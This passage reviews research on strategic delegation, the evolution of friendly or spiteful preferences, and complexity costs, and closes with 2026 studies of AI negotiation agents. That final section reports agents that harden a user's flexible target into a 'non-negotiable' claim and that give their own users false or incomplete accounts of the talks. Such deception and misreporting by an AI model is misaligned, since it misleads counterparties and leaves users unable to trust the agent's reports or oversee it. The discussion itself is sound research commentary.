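The arguments for changing one's preferences assume that the other side notices the change and responds sensibly. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with people who act through delegates, models of evolving populations, and AI systems that negotiate for a user. Nobody in these tests rewrites their own final values. But a delegate's goals can differ from the employer's, and an evolved creature's goals can differ from its own success, so the tests with delegates and evolving populations can show whether such preferences win more resources. The AI studies show how AI systems present one person's preferences and respond to another's.

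### Friendly and hostile delegates

Suppose Ada and Ben own competing shops, and each hires a manager. The number of units each shop sells is 8 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the other shop's price, and the goods cost nothing to supply. If both managers care only about their own shop's profit, they each charge 6.67 and each shop makes 44.4.

Ada could instead hire a manager who gives her profit 60 per cent of the weight and Ben's 40 per cent. This manager doesn't want to take Ben's customers, so he charges 9.09. Ben's manager now faces less competition and raises his price to 7.64, which sends some customers back to Ada. She sells less than before but makes 45.6.

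The same shops could instead decide how many units to supply and let the price fall until they sell them all. Ada gains if Ben supplies less, and he will supply less if he expects her to supply a lot. So she wants a manager who is hostile to Ben, such as one who maximises 1.4 times her profit minus 0.4 times his.

| Managers | Shops set prices (Ada, Ben) | Shops set quantities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
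| both care only about their own shop | 44.4, 44.4 | 73.5, 73.5 |
| only Ada's is friendly (prices) or hostile (quantities) | 45.6, 58.3 | 75.7, 66.1 |
| both are friendly (prices) or hostile (quantities) | 67.2, 67.2 | 67.2, 67.2 |

Economists call the prices strategic complements, because a higher price at one shop gives the other a reason to charge more. The quantities are strategic substitutes, because a larger supply from one shop gives the other a reason to supply less. The toughness game over $100 resembles the quantity version, since Ben does best to yield once Ada is tough. The change that let Ada and Ben disarm resembles the price version. If both owners choose the delegate who serves them best, both gain in the price version and both lose in the quantity version.

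### What people choose in the laboratory

In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) had 180 people play these two games at Tilburg University, with five sessions for each game. The instructions didn't mention shops. Half the people were principals, as economists call those who appoint delegates, and the other half were their delegates.

Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2. The delegate's pay was the weight times the principal's earnings, plus (1 − the weight) times the rival principal's earnings. A weight below 1 therefore made the delegate friendly to the rival, and a weight above 1 made the delegate hostile. All four players saw both weights before the delegates acted. Principals kept each weight for three rounds and then got a new delegate. A session had 24 rounds, and the first three were practice.

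| | Price version | Quantity version |
|---|---|---|
| weight the theory predicts | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| average weight principals chose | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| share of choices that were hostile | about 60% | 74% |
| best weight given how delegates really behaved | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| earnings the theory predicts | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| principals' average earnings | 44.6 | 64.5 |

Results in the quantity version matched the theory's prediction almost exactly. In the price version, the theory predicted that principals would choose friendly delegates, but the average weight was above 1 in all five sessions and showed no sign of falling towards 0.6 over time. Principals were still less hostile in the price version than in the quantity version, as the theory predicted.

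Potters and Yang suggest that principals didn't need friendly delegates in the price version because the delegates cooperated anyway. The delegates set an average price of 7.33, although their assigned weights implied 6.57. If principals foresee this, their best weight rises from 0.6 to 1.10, which is close to what they chose.

The same calculation makes the quantity result less impressive. Given how delegates behaved in the quantity version, the best weight was 1.16, but principals chose 1.38. Principals seem to have been more hostile than was good for them in both versions, so the close match with the predicted 1.4 may be partly luck. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), which Potters and Yang discuss, principals mostly avoided hostile delegates because neutral delegates punished hostile ones until hostility was no longer profitable.

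There is also some evidence from real companies. Potters and Yang cite a 2018 study by Bloomfield of executives' contracts in industries where firms compete on quantity. Pay tied to revenue, which makes managers sell more aggressively, was more common in the more concentrated industries, but only after companies had to disclose executive pay. We would expect this if a delegate's preferences influence rivals only when rivals can see them. However, executive pay may also affect how an industry competes, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

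### Delegates who can't reach a deal

Bargainers who can't agree may get nothing, whereas shops that compete too fiercely still sell something. In the laboratory, people usually bargain very efficiently face to face. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that people did much worse when agents bargained for them, and suggested that this is why bargaining so often fails in real life.

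One reason may be that people pick agents who are too aggressive. In experiments by Hagmann and Feiler, in *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining*, principals did this and ended up worse off than if they had received agents at random. This looks like the toughness game with too many tough players. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found a similar problem in New Jersey wage arbitration. Each side had a strong reason to hire a lawyer, and over the years nearly everyone did, although both sides could have saved money by agreeing not to, apparently without changing the results.

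But delegates aren't always hostile. The legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that clients who don't trust each other could both hire lawyers known for being cooperative. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997) tested this in the laboratory and found that people could sustain more cooperation through such agents than on their own. Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* that hired agents made more generous offers in the ultimatum game than principals did, contrary to several earlier studies. They think the results depend on the agents' contracts and on how much power the other side has to refuse.

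A principal may also have to bargain with her own delegate. *Fairness in Delegated Bargaining* (Lammers, 2010) shows that a selfish delegate can be worth hiring because he is tough with the other side, but he is just as tough when negotiating his own pay.

A delegate can slow talks down even when they succeed. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2020) models a foreign power making offers to a country's leader, who in each period either negotiates in person or sends a diplomat. The diplomat, unlike the leader, knows what the agreement will cost the country, but his interests differ somewhat from hers and he gets credit only for deals he makes himself.

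In some equilibria they agree at once. In others, the foreign power first makes an offer that the diplomat accepts only if the cost is low enough. If he refuses, the foreign power raises its offers slowly because the leader may take over and settle, and the delay hurts everyone. The leader gains from sending the diplomat only through the deals he makes at the start. She would do better if she could commit to leaving the negotiations to him permanently.

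### Preferences that spread because they succeed

Preferences can also come to differ from an agent's interests without anybody choosing them. The indirect evolutionary approach models how this happens. Agents in a population are born with various preferences and meet in pairs. Each does what is best by its own preferences, given what it knows about the other's. Those that end up with the most resources have the most descendants, who inherit their preferences.

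Suppose shopkeepers who run their own shops are born caring to different degrees about their neighbour's profit. The standard result is that the population settles on one weight for the neighbour's profit, with the shopkeeper's own profit counting as 1. In the price game this weight is

κ/(2 − κ),

where κ is the effect of one shop's price on the other's sales. Here κ is 0.8, so the weight is 2/3. This is exactly as friendly as the delegates that the theory of delegation recommends, who gave 40 per cent of the weight to the rival and 60 per cent to their own principal. In the quantity game, κ is effectively −0.8 and the weight is about −0.29, again matching the hostile delegates.

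Evolution and delegation don't always give the same result. Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, compare them in a market where two sellers offer the same good and the price is 1 minus the total they sell. If production costs almost nothing, sellers who care only about profit sell a third of a unit each and make 0.11 each, before fixed costs. Under evolution, sellers come to enjoy selling for its own sake, so each sells 0.4 units and makes 0.08.

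Profit-seeking owners who hire delegates in this market sell the same amount as they would without them. Each owner pays his delegate a fixed sum plus a rate for every unit sold, and the delegate bears the production costs. How much a delegate sells therefore doesn't depend on his rival, so neither owner can make the other's delegate sell less by changing his own delegate's contract. An evolved seller, by contrast, sells less when his rival loves selling, which is why a love of selling spreads. Delegation is also profitable if only one owner can hire a delegate and the other owner responds to that delegate.

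Both effects disappear if nobody can see the other side's preferences or contracts. In a large population, a single seller who secretly came to love selling would get no concessions and would sell too much.

A delegate and an evolved seller also differ in who benefits. A principal judges her delegate's results by her own values, which she never gave up, whereas evolutionary models measure success only by resources. If Ben won galaxies by coming to want what Ada hates, he would succeed by that measure even if the change defeated his original values. Evolutionary models can therefore show which preferences win resources, but not whether an agent should adopt them.

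### When it costs something to think

The standard evolutionary model assumes that everyone responds sensibly to everyone else's preferences. This leaves sensible agents open to exploitation. For example, a hostile shopkeeper can make a reasonable neighbour supply less. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton therefore add agents who take the same action whoever they meet.

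In the price game, friendly shopkeepers charge each other 12. Newcomers who charge 12 whatever their neighbour is like make the same profit and can spread by chance. A population that always charges the selfish price of 6.67 is also stable in the weak sense that newcomers can at best match its profit. So evolution no longer favours friendly preferences over every alternative once fixed actions are possible.

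Now suppose that working out the best response to a neighbour costs a little, while setting a fixed price costs nothing. Shopkeepers who always charge 12 then do slightly better than the friendly ones they imitate. But a rival can undercut them by charging 8.8, and so make 77.4 instead of 67.2. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, however small the cost, only one stable population remains, in which every shop always charges 6.67 and makes 44.4.

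Altruism and spite could still evolve, because real agents face many different situations, and an agent that relies on fixed actions has to learn a separate one for each. A single attitude towards others may serve for all of them. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised agents 0.00001 for reasoning about the other player and about 0.001 or 0.002 for each rule they used. The populations had ten members and evolved for 30 rounds.

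Altruism or spite usually returned, depending on the mix of games. Mild altruism resulted when players' actions helped each other in half the games and harmed each other equally strongly in the other half. When at most 70 per cent of games were harmful, a high enough penalty for using separate rules gave the population the best results of any penalty tested. At 90 per cent, the population became spiteful and did nearly as badly as it could. Fixed actions won when the two games were almost identical or one was extremely rare.

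These results depend heavily on the size of the charges. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the charge for an extra rule at roughly the lowest level that almost always made reasoning agents win, which was at least 100 times the charge for reasoning. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a new habit for every situation could well be more demanding than reasoning in general. So the simulations show that altruism and spite can survive for this reason, but not how often they do.

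Complexity also weakens an argument that evolution should eliminate wasteful preferences. The argument is that mutants could enter a wasteful population by behaving like everyone else when they meet non-mutants and cooperating when they meet each other. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. But the mutants have to recognise each other and maintain two kinds of behaviour. If this takes more resources than following a fixed rule, they can't spread in a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium.

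### AI negotiators in 2026

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI systems trained together may also develop altruism or spite, because training reinforces successful behaviour and often penalises complexity. People already use AI systems as delegates in negotiations.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families in seven negotiation games. The games included selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and sharing out camping supplies. In half of the 11,200 runs, both agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent could also consult its user during the talks and needed the user's consent to a deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

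In 17.35 per cent of runs with a user present, agents told the other side that a flexible preference was fixed, compared with 2.92 per cent of runs without a user. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

This is misreporting of the kind Ben might try, except that here the delegate does it without permission. It doesn't seem to have helped much. Agents with users earned 13.7 per cent more on average, but the correlation between hardening a preference and the payout was only 0.08. But this is fairly weak evidence that hardening is useless. The researchers didn't randomly assign agents to do it, so agents may do it mainly when talks are going badly, which would hide some of its benefit.

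Most of the extra earnings seem to have come from what users told their agents. When the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user gave real advice but only before the talks, the gain was 7 per cent. The gain was not significant in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where the players also need to find good trades.

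The agents also misled their own users. In about 13 per cent of runs with a fully involved user, the agent gave the user a false account of the talks or left out an important alternative. In one case, it urged the user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. So someone who sends an AI delegate with deliberately tough preferences can't rely on its reports to judge whether the toughness is working. But these users were simulated, and real people might notice more or behave differently.

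A deal can also depend on what one side knows about the other's preferences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the Qwen3-235B model negotiate the sale of a car. They negotiated ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side had randomly chosen preferences about them. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations in each case. They scored results from 0, the point at which a side would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

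| Who knows the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted did worse, and their buyers did better, even though this knowledge should have let sellers charge for giving way on things that mattered to the buyer. The AI models understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way.

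Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 supported the main results. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well bargain better.

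With negotiators like these, changing one's first offer may be more useful than changing what one wants. In 123 negotiations over a saloon car, the first price named predicted the final price well, while the importance of price to either side hardly predicted it. A buyer who came to care more about price would gain little with these models unless the change also led him to open with a lower offer, which he could do without changing his preferences.
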